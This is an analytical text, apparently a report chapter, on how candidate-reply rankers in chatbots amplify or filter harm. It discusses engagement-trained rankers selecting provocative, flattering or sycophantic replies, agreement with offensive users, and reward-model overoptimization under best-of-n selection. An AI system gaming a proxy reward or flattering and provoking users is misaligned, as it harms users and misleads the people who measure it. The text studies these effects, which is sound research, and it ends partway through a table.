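Training can also make a generator too agreeable. Viola's SpolinBot learned from about 68,000 pairs of lines that follow the "yes, and" rule of improvised theater, which is to accept what your partner has said and add to it. This suits small talk, but it can easily lead the generator to agree with a bigoted remark, which is the yea-sayer effect. Viola used a template to answer messages that its classifier judged offensive, so the risk came from offensive messages that the classifier missed.

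Neural replies can also get worse over several turns, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. According to Stanford HAI's *How to Create Better Chatbot Conversations*, the Chirpy Cardinal team limited neural generation to a few turns at a time because it tended to drift off topic.

The usual problem with templates is the rule that decides when to use them, not their wording. One of Elizabot's rules in MILABOT matched messages of the form "What ..." and replied "Why do you ask?" That reply is dull but harmless for most questions. It would be dangerous if a user asked "What happens if I take all my pills?"

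Alana's 2018 replies to abusive users included "Do you talk to your mother like that?", which would insult a polite user. On a test set, 16% of the messages that Alana's classifier flagged as offensive belonged in another category, though some of these may have been sexual or hateful rather than polite. The team also removed some templates from its Eliza bot because they sounded too rude or challenging. The system repeats a misplaced template whenever its rule matches, so developers are more likely to notice it than any particular neural output.

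Some candidates combine two sources. For example, one of Viola's templates introduced a Reddit headline with words such as "my bot friend told me that". A developer had written the opening, but the risk came from the headline. A team that counted harmful replies by source might wrongly attribute a harmful headline to the template.

### The selection formula for several sources

With a single generator, the harm rate $P(n)$ depended only on the candidates' percentiles. In a mixed pool, it depends on their actual scores, because a weak generator's best replies may score lower than a strong generator's average ones.

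Suppose that each generator submits one candidate and that, for a given message, their scores are independent. Let $f_i(s)$ be the probability density of generator $i$'s score, and let $F_j(s)$ be the probability that generator $j$'s candidate scores below $s$. Generator $i$ wins at score $s$ if its candidate gets that score and all the others get less, which has density

$$f_i(s)\prod_{j\neq i}F_j(s).$$

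Integrating this density over all scores gives generator $i$'s win share, the fraction of turns on which the system sends that generator's reply. A generator that produces no reply on a turn counts as scoring below all the others on that turn.

Now let $h_i(s)$ be the probability that a candidate from generator $i$ with score $s$ is harmful, and suppose that generator $i$ draws $n_i$ candidates. All the candidates from generator $j$ score below $s$ with probability $F_j(s)^{n_j}$, so the harm rate of the selected replies is

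$$P=\sum_i\int h_i(s)\,n_i\,f_i(s)\,F_i(s)^{n_i-1}\prod_{j\neq i}F_j(s)^{n_j}\,ds.$$

If there is only one generator, this reduces to the earlier formula for $P(n)$.

The formula also shows why the average harm rate of a source that seldom wins is a poor guide to the harm it causes. Such a source wins mainly when its candidate scores unusually high, so users hear its highest-scoring replies and almost none of its typical output. For example, MILABOT's final system extremely rarely chose replies from VHREDRedditPolitics, one of its retrieval models. The safety of those few replies would have depended on the model's highest-scoring candidates.

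### One template against many neural candidates

Suppose that a template always scores 0, while a neural generator's candidates have normally distributed scores with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The ranker therefore considers the average neural candidate worse than the template. The template wins only if every neural candidate scores below 0. One candidate does so with probability 0.841, so with $n$ draws the neural generator wins with probability

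$$1-0.841^{\,n}.$$

This is 16% with one draw, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. The two sources are about even at four draws.

Suppose the template is harmless and 1% of neural candidates are harmful, regardless of their score.

| Neural draws | Neural win share | Pool harm rate | Output harm rate | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.50% | 0.16% | 0.32 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.83% | 0.58% | 0.69 |
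| 20 | 97% | 0.95% | 0.97% | 1.02 |

The ranker in this example doesn't favor harmful neural replies over harmless ones, so without the template the harm rate would stay at 1%. Users receive six times as many harmful replies with twenty draws as with one because neural replies displace the template more often.

This is hard to see from the amplification factor. At five draws the factor is still 0.69, which counts as filtering harm, yet users receive more than three times as many harmful replies as they did with one draw. The extra neural candidates have also raised the pool harm rate. The average score of the selected reply rises from 0.08 with one draw to about 0.87 with twenty, so a team that watched only the score would have good reason to add more draws.

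The template offers some protection because no neural candidate that scores below 0 can win. If every harmful candidate scored below 0, users would never receive one, no matter how many candidates the system drew.

Real neural generators do better on some messages than on others, so their share of turns won grows more slowly as the number of draws increases. Suppose the neural mean is 0 on half of all messages and −2 on the other half, so that the overall mean is still −1. The neural generator then wins 26% of turns with one draw, 54% with five and 68% with twenty. It soon wins almost every turn where its mean is 0, and after that more draws help it only where its mean is −2.

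Repeated draws mainly benefit neural generators, because a fixed template gives the same sentence every time and repeating a search on the same index normally returns the same text. A retrieval system can still enter more candidates by submitting its second- and third-best matches, but these will usually fit the message less well.

### Score spread and calibration

The spread of a generator's scores can matter as much as their average. This table keeps the neural mean at −1 and the template's score at 0, and changes only the standard deviation:

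| Standard deviation of neural scores | Win share, 1 draw | Win share, 5 draws | Win share, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 97% |
| 2 | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |

A wider spread means more very high scores and more very low ones. The very low scores carry no extra penalty, because the system sends the template instead. But a wider spread can make a generator that is ahead on average win less often. If the neural mean were +1, a single draw would win 84% of the time with a standard deviation of 1 and only 69% with a standard deviation of 2.

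A ranker is poorly calibrated between sources if it gives equally good replies different scores depending on where they came from. In the example, scoring every neural candidate half a point too high has exactly the same effect on the win shares as doubling the standard deviation. With five draws, the neural generator would win 84% of turns instead of 58%, though its replies would be no better. HokieBot's hand-set bonuses and penalties were an attempt to correct such errors.

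Alana's first trained ranker had a severe version of the problem. Papaioannou and colleagues used movie dialogue, Twitter conversations and old chatbot logs to train it to distinguish real replies from randomly chosen ones. It learned only to prefer replies that resembled those datasets, and it did poorly in real conversations.

Alana's hand-built ranker gave retrieved news an advantage. It put a weight of 3 on names that a candidate shared with the user's message, and the news bot searched for articles containing those names, so its candidates tended to have the feature that the ranker weighted most heavily. Positive sentiment got a weight of only 0.025 for each turn of context, so whether the news was upsetting had very little effect on its ranking.

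In MILABOT, the error began with the human labels. Serban and colleagues noticed that annotators overrated generic replies, which are acceptable once but tedious when repeated. They therefore changed every "excellent" label to "good" for four sources: Alicebot, Elizabot, a set of stock phrases and a model that retrieved movie subtitles. One source of movie facts had a bug during labeling, so they capped all its labels at "poor". Because the ranker's input included which source each reply came from, that cap could have trained the ranker to avoid the movie facts even after the bug was gone.

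The team made these corrections to improve conversations, not to reduce harm. Lowering the scores of bland sources makes the others more likely to be chosen, including the models that retrieved Reddit comments and search results. Conversations probably became more interesting, but users may also have heard more text that nobody on the team had read, in place of text a developer had checked.

### What MILABOT and Viola selected

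Serban and colleagues trained several selection policies for MILABOT, and these favored very different sources. Off-policy REINFORCE, which learned from user ratings, strongly favored Alicebot's generic template replies. Q-learning AMT, which learned from simulated conversations, chose Alicebot much less often and tended to favor Google search results and readers' comments on *Washington Post* articles.

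The Q-learning policy also often chose fun facts. In 500 simulated conversations, it did so on 347 turns where a third policy, trained directly on the crowdsourced labels, would have chosen Alicebot. Serban and colleagues call the REINFORCE policy risk averse and the Q-learning policy risk tolerant. The risk they mean is a reply that derails the conversation, so these terms don't indicate which policy sent more harmful replies.

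Users didn't consistently rate one policy higher than the other. In the first live test, the Q-learning policy averaged 3.15 out of 5 and the REINFORCE policy 2.86, a significant difference. The Q-learning policy scored 2.92 to REINFORCE's 3.06 in the second test and 3.06 to 3.03 in the third, but neither difference was significant. Policies with similar ratings can still expose users to quite different risks. If one newspaper comment in a thousand were harmful and the other sources were harmless, a policy that sent comments on 30% of turns would send six times as many harmful replies as one that sent them on 5%.

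Alana's 2018 version mostly chose replies using a priority list instead of scores. The list put the Reddit bot above the news and Wikipedia bots, so a Reddit joke could be chosen over a relevant article even if the article fit the message better. Cercas Curry and colleagues report that, on the same day, 200 conversations with Reddit replies had an average rating of 3.52 and 147 without them averaged 3.21. Reddit jokes may have made users happier, but satisfied users also tend to talk longer, which gives the Reddit bot more chances to appear.

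Viola selected BlenderBot most often, followed by SpolinBot and then NRG, which it called five times in parallel. If every candidate had been equally likely to be selected, Viola would have chosen NRG about five times as often as a generator it called once. Even allowing for late replies and those removed by the guardrails, Cho and colleagues' counts suggest that NRG's candidates usually scored lower than BlenderBot's, and that the extra calls only partly compensated.

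BlenderBot may have had an advantage apart from the quality of its replies. Its training data included Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between people getting to know each other, and Viola's poly-encoder was trained on a dataset based on the same collection. Like Alana's first ranker, the poly-encoder may have favored text similar to its training data. But conversations with BlenderBot replies also received fairly high ratings, so users seem to have liked them too. Cho and colleagues later trained the poly-encoder on candidates from Viola's own pool, which should have reduced any such bias. Because they changed rankers during the competition, the counts may also combine results from more than one ranker.

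All three of Viola's most-selected sources were neural, so much of what its users heard was text that nobody had read beforehand.

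## What the ranker is trained to reward

To train a ranker, a team needs examples of good and bad replies, so it has to decide what counts as good. Some teams paid people to rate replies one at a time. Others used what users did next, such as whether they answered, how long they kept talking and how many stars they gave. These labels usually reflect harm only indirectly, so whether a ranker learns to avoid harmful replies or favor them depends on the labels those replies tend to get.

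For labels taken from user behavior, a short equation makes this exact. Let $y$ be 1 if the user does what the team hopes for after reply $a$ in conversation $h$, for example by sending another message. An accurate classifier gives each reply the score $r(h,a) = P(y=1 \mid h,a)$. The average scores of harmful and harmless replies then differ by

$$E[r \mid \text{harmful}] - E[r \mid \text{harmless}] = P(y=1 \mid \text{harmful}) - P(y=1 \mid \text{harmless}).$$

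Suppose 97% of users answer a provocative remark and 95% answer an ordinary one. Provocative candidates then score higher on average, so they are usually more common among the responses sent than among the candidates. A gap of two percentage points can be enough, because the system sends the top candidate however small its lead. The harm rate rises in the same way when harmful candidates tend to outscore harmless ones.

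Teams can also use the same labels to train the generator, which changes the candidates. Most of the following experiments changed only the ranker, so they measure the effect of selection.

### Seven ways to rank BlenderBot's candidates

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several behavioral labels on the same generator. They started from 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot sent to the public between August 2022 and January 2023, along with the users' answers. Under the simplest label, a message was good if the user answered it at all. Other labels required an answer of at least 5 words, an answer of at least 20 words, or an answer of at least 5 words that existing emotion and sentiment classifiers rated as joyful, positive or not negative. For each label, the team trained a new classifier to predict it from the conversation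 and BlenderBot's message alone.

At test time, a BlenderBot model with about three billion parameters generated 20 candidates, and the system sent the one the classifier scored highest. The baseline was BlenderBot without reranking. As a control, the team also ranked the 20 candidates by the probability BlenderBot assigned to them.

Crowdworkers compared each version's replies with the baseline's, and the preference column below gives the percentage of comparisons the version won minus the percentage it lost. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 judged whether each reply was controversial, unfriendly or insincere.

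| What the ranker rewards | Preference over baseline | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking (baseline) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% |
| Probability under BlenderBot (control) | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| Any answer | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% |
| Answer of 20 or more words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Answer of 5 or more words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
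| 5 or more words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| 5 or more words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 or more words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% |

Controversial replies were nearly three times as common when the ranker selected for any answer from the user as when it selected for a joyful one, with the same generator and number of candidates. The control suggests that picking one of 20 candidates doesn't raise the rate by itself. Pang and colleagues suspect that the first ranker scored replies higher if they provoked the user into answering again.

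That ranker raised the average classifier score only slightly, from 0.957 for the baseline's replies to 0.999 for the ones it selected, because the classifier already predicted that almost all of the baseline's replies would get an answer. The classifier was also only 67.8% accurate on a test set where half the messages had received an answer. The ranker's choices still appear to have shifted the tone of the conversation, but crowdworkers liked them no better than the baseline's replies.

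Crowdworkers most preferred the ranker trained to elicit answers of 20 words or more, but it also tied for the highest rate of unfriendly replies. A long answer can be a sign of interest or a tirade, and the label counts both as success. A team choosing by average preference would have picked this ranker over the joy ranker, which had half as many unfriendly replies and half as many controversial ones.

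The joy ranker had the highest rate of insincere replies, at 22.5%, though close to the baseline's 20.0%. Rewarding happy reactions may therefore do little to prevent false claims or flattery, which can also make users happy.

### How much the BlenderBot results can support

The rates appear to come from 200 replies per ranker, which is the sample size that Pang and colleagues give for their supporting results. On that basis, 17.0% is 34 replies and 24.5% is 49. The paper gives no intervals for these rates, but a standard calculation that treats the samples as independent gives these:

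| Difference in controversial replies | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any answer, compared with baseline | +7.5 | −0.4 to +15.4 |
| Any answer, compared with control | +8.5 | +0.7 to +16.3 |
| Joyful answer, compared with baseline | −8.5 | −15.0 to −2.0 |
| Any answer, compared with joyful answer | +16.0 | +8.9 to +23.1 |

The rise over the baseline could be chance, but the gap between the two rankers is much harder to explain that way. For unfriendly replies, neither the rise from 9.0% to 12.5% nor the fall to 6.0% is distinguishable from chance. The table also shows only a few comparisons selected from many, so the intervals that barely exclude zero are somewhat suspect.

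The model judge adds another uncertainty. GPT-3.5's labels matched the researchers' own judgments of these behaviors more than 90% of the time, but if 9% of replies are unfriendly, a judge that always answered "no" would match them 91% of the time. Errors that affect every ranker's replies equally would make the differences between rankers look smaller than they are. More worryingly, the judge may make more errors on one ranker's style than on another's, for example by labeling blunt questions as confrontational.

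A controversial reply isn't always harmful. The researchers point out that a system that avoids controversy may also avoid serious talk about injustice or a user's bad day. A property found in 17% of ordinary replies also isn't rare. If one reply in a thousand were dangerous, a sample of 200 would probably contain none. The experiment shows that the training label can change how often a ranker selects an undesirable kind of reply, but it can't show how the label affects the selection of medical advice that is wrong once in a thousand times.

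The results also do not give an exact amplification factor. Dividing 24.5% by 17.0% gives 1.4, but the comparison is with BlenderBot's usual reply, which may differ from a random pick among the 20 candidates. The control cannot stand in for a random pick because it also favors certain candidates. BlenderBot is also old and small by 2026 standards, and a newer generator might give any ranker fewer controversial candidates.

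### Rewarding engagement in a companion app

Chai Research used almost the same label with real users. Its app, which had millions of daily users, lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that drew four replies from a language model fine-tuned on novels and sent the one a reward model scored highest. In its simplest version, the reward model predicted whether the user would send another message.

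Selecting replies with a reward model trained on 12 million examples made conversations 51% longer. Raising the number of candidates from four to eight lengthened them by another 7%, and raising it from four to sixteen lengthened them by 14%. The company stayed with four because each doubling doubled the computation needed, and slower replies shortened conversations.

Longer conversations didn't always bring more users back. In a 30-day test, the team compared a ranker that predicted whether the conversation would continue with one that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one:

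| What the ranker predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Both figures are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. Irvine and colleagues report no rate of harmful replies for any version, so the tests don't show whether longer conversations or better retention came with more harm. The BlenderBot experiment gives some reason to worry about the first ranker, which also rewarded any further message. But Chai used a different generator, different users and four candidates instead of twenty, so the result may not carry over.

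The label based on requests for a new reply also has a weakness, because it depends on what the user wants. Many users would reject an offensive reply, which would teach the ranker to avoid similar ones. But a user who wanted abusive role-play might reject a polite refusal and accept the abusive reply that followed, which would teach the ranker to treat the refusal as the worse reply.

Chai also trained rankers on star ratings, which run from one to four on its app. A ranker trained to predict at least two stars lengthened conversations by about 9%, and one trained to predict at least three lengthened them by about 10%. One trained to predict four stars lengthened them by only 1%, within the margin of error. Avoiding replies that users disliked seems to have helped more than seeking out the ones they liked best. This is mildly encouraging for preventing harm, but only 1.6% of ratings were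 one star, and the paper doesn't report what those users objected to.

### Ratings and conversation length as labels

The Alexa Prize teams had ratings only for whole conversations, which made it hard to tell which replies had affected the rating. Alana's team therefore gave every reply the label of the conversation it came from. In *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation*, one version of the ranker learned to distinguish replies in conversations rated 4 or 5 from those in conversations rated 1 or 2. Another learned to distinguish replies in long conversations from those in short ones.

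The team tested both versions on 24,982 replies that users had praised, with remarks like "that's pretty cool", each paired with a reply drawn at random from the data. With 500,000 training examples each, the rating version ranked the praised reply first 84.7% of the time and the length version 82.4%. With more data, the length version reached 87%. But a random reply is usually off topic, so this mainly tests whether the ranker can recognize a reply that fits. It is a weak test of how the ranker chooses between two relevant replies when one is harmful.

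Conversation length was a mixed signal, even by the team's own figures. It correlated with the number of turns containing positive feedback (0.67), but also with the number containing negative feedback (0.49), partly because a longer conversation has more room for both. Still, a conversation in which the user argues with the system for ten minutes can supply dozens of replies that are treated as good examples.

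Conversation length can provide a training signal when ratings are missing. Fewer than half of the conversations received a rating, and Serban and colleagues thought that users who left without giving one were likely to be dissatisfied. If a user hears something offensive in the second minute and says "stop" without giving a rating, a ranker trained on length may learn from the short conversation, while one trained on ratings learns nothing from it. If the user stays to complain and then gives one star, the rating is the better label.

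A rating of a whole conversation can hide one bad reply. If a socialbot makes 20 replies, one of them offensive, and the user still gives the conversation five stars, all 20 become positive examples. Ratings are also hard to predict from individual replies. The MILABOT team trained a model on 3,255 rated conversations and tested it on 1,085 others. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with users' ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

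Training the ranker on ratings made little difference to Alana's live results in 2017. Papaioannou and colleagues report an average of 3.28 stars from 272 conversations with a linear ranker trained on ratings, and 3.26 from 191 with the hand-built one. They take this as a sign of improvement, but a difference this small could easily be chance. The system removed profanity before ranking the candidates, so the comparison doesn't test how either ranker would have treated it.

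Saha, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Proto*, found that users' ratings of their socialbot in the 2021 competition rose with conversation length and then fell. They attribute the decline to repeated topics. A ranker that rewarded every extra turn equally would still favor responses that prolong conversations users had stopped enjoying.

To train a generator, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit threads, on Viola's conversations that had received at least four stars or lasted more than 20 turns. They dropped very short conversations and replies from rule-based generators. Any harmful neural reply left in those conversations became a training example, which could make similar replies more common among the candidates passed to the ranker. Cho and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

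### The labels behind MILABOT's ranker

Labels for individual replies avoid the problem of assigning blame. MILABOT's team collected 199,678 of them from crowdworkers, who saw part of a conversation with four candidate replies and rated how appropriate each one was, from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent". Serban and colleagues then trained a neural network to estimate the probability of each label and used the expected label as the score:

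$$s(h,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,P(k \mid h,a).$$

On labels held back for testing, this score had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the crowdworkers' ratings. Selecting replies by this score made the share of "very poor" replies about 30 percentage points lower than with a random pick, and about 10 points lower than with a policy that sent Alicebot's template replies whenever they were available. About 8% of the selected replies were "excellent", more than double the share under any of the simpler policies. But about 46% were "poor" or "very poor", partly because some pools contained nothing better.

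These figures measure appropriateness, not harm. A ranker could avoid most "very poor" replies by learning to recognize irrelevant ones, and still do badly on the few dangerous ones. If one candidate in a thousand was harmful, the 137,549 training labels would have included only about 138 harmful examples.

A small risk of a terrible reply also lowers a candidate's expected label only slightly. A candidate with a 90% chance of being "excellent" and a 10% chance of being "very poor" scores 4.6, which beats the 4 scored by a candidate certain to be "good". This ranking is sensible if the worst outcome is a dull turn, but less so if a "very poor" reply might tell someone how much alcohol to drink with a painkiller, because the scale has no label below 1.

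### What masking may have hidden

Before the crowdworkers saw the conversations and candidates, the team replaced profanity with asterisks. The masking was imperfect, so the instructions also warned about obscene language. Serban and colleagues don't measure how the masking affected the ranker, but it could have weakened one of the clearest signs that a reply was unacceptable.

Crowdworkers could tell that a word was missing but often couldn't tell whether it was a mild curse or a slur. Suppose a reply with a slur deserved "very poor" but its masked version was rated "acceptable" (3). The ranker would learn to score similar replies at about 3, above any reply it expected to be "poor". Nearly half of the replies it selected were poor or worse, so the alternatives to a reply scored at 3 would often have been weak.

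Masking may have done no damage. Some crowdworkers probably gave any reply with asterisks the lowest rating, which would have penalized mild curses as heavily as slurs. The team could have tested this by asking people to rate the same replies with and without masking.

The crowdworkers also saw at most the last four messages of a conversation. If a user had mentioned being nine years old six messages earlier, a flirtatious reply might have looked merely odd to them. This limit made their task easier, but it hid context that could make an otherwise acceptable reply harmful.

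### Negative reactions in the live tests

MILABOT's live tests are an indirect check on these labels, because the team counted how many user messages had negative sentiment. The first test compared six policies, with about 200 users each. The ± ranges are 95% intervals.

| Policy | What it learned from | Negative user messages |
|---|---|---|
| Evibot + Alicebot | Nothing; a fixed rule | 5.63% ± 1.27 |
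| Supervised AMT | Crowdworkers' labels | 8.06% ± 1.38 |
| Supervised Learned Reward | Crowdworkers' labels, then predicted user ratings | 6.46% ± 1.29 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE | Crowdworkers' labels, then user ratings and sentiment | 6.25% ± 1.28 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE Learned Reward | Crowdworkers' labels, then predicted ratings and user sentiment | 6.90% ± 1.45 |
| Q-learning AMT | Crowdworkers' labels, then simulated conversations | 5.41% ± 1.16 |

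The policy trained only on the crowdworkers' labels had the highest share of negative messages, 2.4 percentage points above the fixed rule (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 4.3, if the two estimates are independent). So a ranker can choose replies that crowdworkers consider more appropriate and still get more negative messages from users. The same policy also had the highest share of positive messages, at 4.00%, so its replies may have provoked stronger reactions of both kinds.

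In training, the two REINFORCE policies got no reward for a reply if the user's next message was negative. This didn't clearly help, since neither policy ended up with a lower share of negative user messages than the fixed rule. The policies learned from only a few thousand conversations, which may have been too few for the withheld reward to make a difference.

Later tests compared only two policies, REINFORCE and Q-learning. In the second test, 7.97% of messages were negative with REINFORCE and 7.61% with Q-learning, each with an interval of about ±0.85. In the third, the shares were 7.36% ± 1.22 and 6.67% ± 0.98. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The share for Q-learning had risen by about two points since the first test, which suggests that a change in the socialbot's users, or in what they expected from it, mattered more than the choice between these policies.

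A negative message from a user is a poor measure of harm. Users may be annoyed because speech recognition failed or the system repeated a question, and someone who makes a racist remark may be pleased when the system agrees.

### Viola's good and bad labels

Viola's annotators had a simpler task than MILABOT's. They marked each candidate as "good" or "bad" for a friendly and unbiased socialbot to say next. Because the instructions mentioned bias, a prejudiced reply should have counted as bad even if it was fluent and relevant. But Cho and colleagues also told the annotators to assume every statement was true, since the ranker could not check facts. A friendly reply that gave the wrong dose of a medicine could therefore be marked "good".

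The annotators saw only candidates that had passed the guardrails. The labeled data therefore included offensive text that the guardrails had missed, which is the kind the ranker would have to score in use, but few examples of the kinds they caught. If the team had later loosened the guardrails, the ranker would have had to score kinds of text that were largely absent from those data. The annotators could also skip candidates they were unsure about, and the team removed all 942 skipped candidates. Some may have been borderline cases, for which labels are most useful to a ranker.

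The researchers tested several rankers on 488 turns with at least two candidates:

| Ranker | Turns on which it picked a "good" reply |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.86% |
| Amazon's conversation evaluator | 57.30% |
| Poly-encoder before training on Viola's labels | 58.19% |
| Poly-encoder, good replies contrasted with replies from other conversations | 59.07% |
| Poly-encoder, good replies contrasted with bad candidates for the same message | 69.47% |

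The last two rankers were trained on the same good replies and differed mainly in their bad examples. A reply from another conversation is usually bad because it is irrelevant, so a ranker can reject it based on its topic. To learn to reject relevant but rude replies, a ranker needs such replies among its bad examples. Viola's own rejected candidates were much closer to such replies than random replies were.

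Even the best version picked a bad reply on about 31% of turns, although some of those turns had no good candidate. The team deployed it, and Viola's average rating rose from 3.361 to 3.395 within a week. Technical faults were also affecting ratings during the competition, so the new ranker may not have caused the increase.

### Rewarding replies that sound human

The poly-encoder first learned to pick out the reply a person had actually written, on Reddit and then in Persona-Chat conversations, before it learned from any of Viola's labels. Labels of this kind are easy to get because every recorded conversation supplies them, but they also reward the ranker for choosing whatever people tend to say, including things a chatbot shouldn't repeat.

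One of those things is agreement with offensive remarks. *Just Say No* (2021) examined 2,000 Reddit threads in which crowdworkers had labeled offensive language and whether each reply agreed with earlier comments. People agreed with toxic comments in 42% of their replies and with safe comments in 13%. DialoGPT, which several of Viola's generators are based on, was also about twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

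DialoGPT learned from human conversations to agree more often with toxic comments than with safe ones, and no ranker was involved. But a ranker trained to recognize human replies could learn the same habit. The odds that a person agrees are about 0.72 to 1 after a toxic comment and 0.15 to 1 after a safe one. A ranker that matched this behavior would favor an agreeing reply almost five times as strongly, in terms of odds, after a toxic comment. Having several candidates would give it more chances to find one that agreed.

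Proto shows a milder problem with human-sounding replies. One of its two rankers, DialogRPT, scored how human-like each candidate was. When a user mentioned playing tennis, it chose a BlenderBot reply that included "I love playing it with my friends." The other ranker, a poly-encoder, chose a definition of tennis. Saha and colleagues give this as an example of how the rankers differ, but one example can't establish how often either ranker chose replies that falsely claimed to be human. Still, Viola's guardrails were meant to remove replies like the one DialogRPT chose.

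Changing the generator can reduce agreement with offensive users. In *Just Say No*, the best method for steering a model's output reduced agreement with offensive comments by 19% and produced 29% fewer offensive replies than the unmodified model. A ranker could also learn to penalize agreement, but it would need enough training examples in which a candidate that agrees with an offensive message is labeled as bad. Viola's data probably contained few such examples, because the system answered the offensive messages it detected with a template instead of ranking candidates.

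## How errors in the score grow under selection

A ranker's score is an estimate, so even a ranker trained on good labels scores some replies too high and others too low. Picking the top-scoring candidate favors replies the ranker has overrated, and a larger pool gives the ranker more chances to make a large error. Whether this makes harmful replies more common depends on which candidates get the large errors.

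### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a pool holds three mediocre replies, each with a true quality of 0, and the ranker's errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option falls short of its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most.

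The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates. It averages 1.16 standard deviations with five candidates and 1.87 with twenty. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about two for thirty candidates. With a thousand, the average is only 3.24.

Selecting the best of many candidates can undermine a minimum score. Suppose a system sends a fallback response whenever its best candidate scores below 1. A single worthless reply passes that threshold 16% of the time, but the best of 20 worthless replies passes it 97% of the time. If a team chose the threshold by looking at single replies, the fallback would almost never appear.

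A ranker can also be accurate overall but badly wrong about the candidate it ranks highest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example with a straight line fitted to the outcomes of treatments at randomly chosen levels between 0 and 1. The line can have a small average error, but because it slopes upward, the model recommends the highest level, where the real outcome is zero. Neither randomized data nor testing on separate data prevents this mistake, because few data points lie near the recommended level.

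### What ordinary noise can and can't do

In a real pool some replies are better than others, so a high score reflects both merit and luck. Let $X$ be a reply's true quality and $Z$ an independent error, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of a reply with score $s$:

$$E[X \mid X+Z=s] = E[X] + \bigl(s - E[X] - E[Z]\bigr)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

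If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, on average half of a candidate's lead in score reflects better quality. The highest-scoring of 20 candidates then scores 2.64 above average, and its quality is 1.32 above average. With 100 candidates, its score is 3.55 above average and its quality 1.77. Adding candidates therefore still improves the reply, but by half as much as the scores suggest.

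Noise can't amplify harm if it has the same distribution for harmful and harmless replies. Suppose a harmless reply is worth 1 and a harmful one 0, and the ranker adds such noise to both. The scores of harmful replies then have the same spread as those of harmless replies, shifted down by one point, so a harmful reply is never more likely than a harmless one to score above a given threshold. The amplification factor therefore stays at or below 1 for every $n$, however noisy the ranker is. If the noise is much larger than the one-point difference, selection no longer reduces harm, but it doesn't increase it.

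Selection can amplify harm only if the ranker makes different errors on harmful replies than on harmless ones. It might overrate harmful replies on average, as a ranker trained to provoke answers could, or its errors on them might be larger.

### A measured decline in true quality

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the resulting preferences. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters generated the candidate replies.

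For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score over a random reply rose and then fell, following

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

KL divergence measures how far selection moves the distribution of replies from the original. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly errors reduce it as $d$ grows. The gain in quality, $\alpha d - \beta d^2$, has slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so it peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. Past $d = \alpha/\beta$, a random reply would be better on average than the selected one.

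The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, and it predicted the new results well. It has no comparable support beyond $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the quality of their selections declined less as selection became stronger. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that a better generator doesn't make strong selection with a flawed ranker much safer.

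Under the normal assumptions above, expected quality always rises with the score, so noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep giving them higher scores after extra length stops helping. In a dialogue system, the same could happen with flattery or provocation.

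Khalaf and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in true quality in some of their runs with a different judge, a gold model trained on human preferences. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of the gold model's comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong.

### Are dialogue pools large enough for the decline?

If $P$ is the distribution of selected replies and $Q$ the original one, then

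$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the value follows from the winner's percentile, which has density $n u^{n-1}$ where a random candidate's has density 1:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last two columns below show $R(d)$ calculated from these values for two hypothetical rankers, one whose gain peaks at 20 candidates and one whose gain peaks at 1,000.

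| $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | Share of peak gain, peak at 20 | Share of peak gain, peak at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 86% | 60% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.43 | 100% | 83% |
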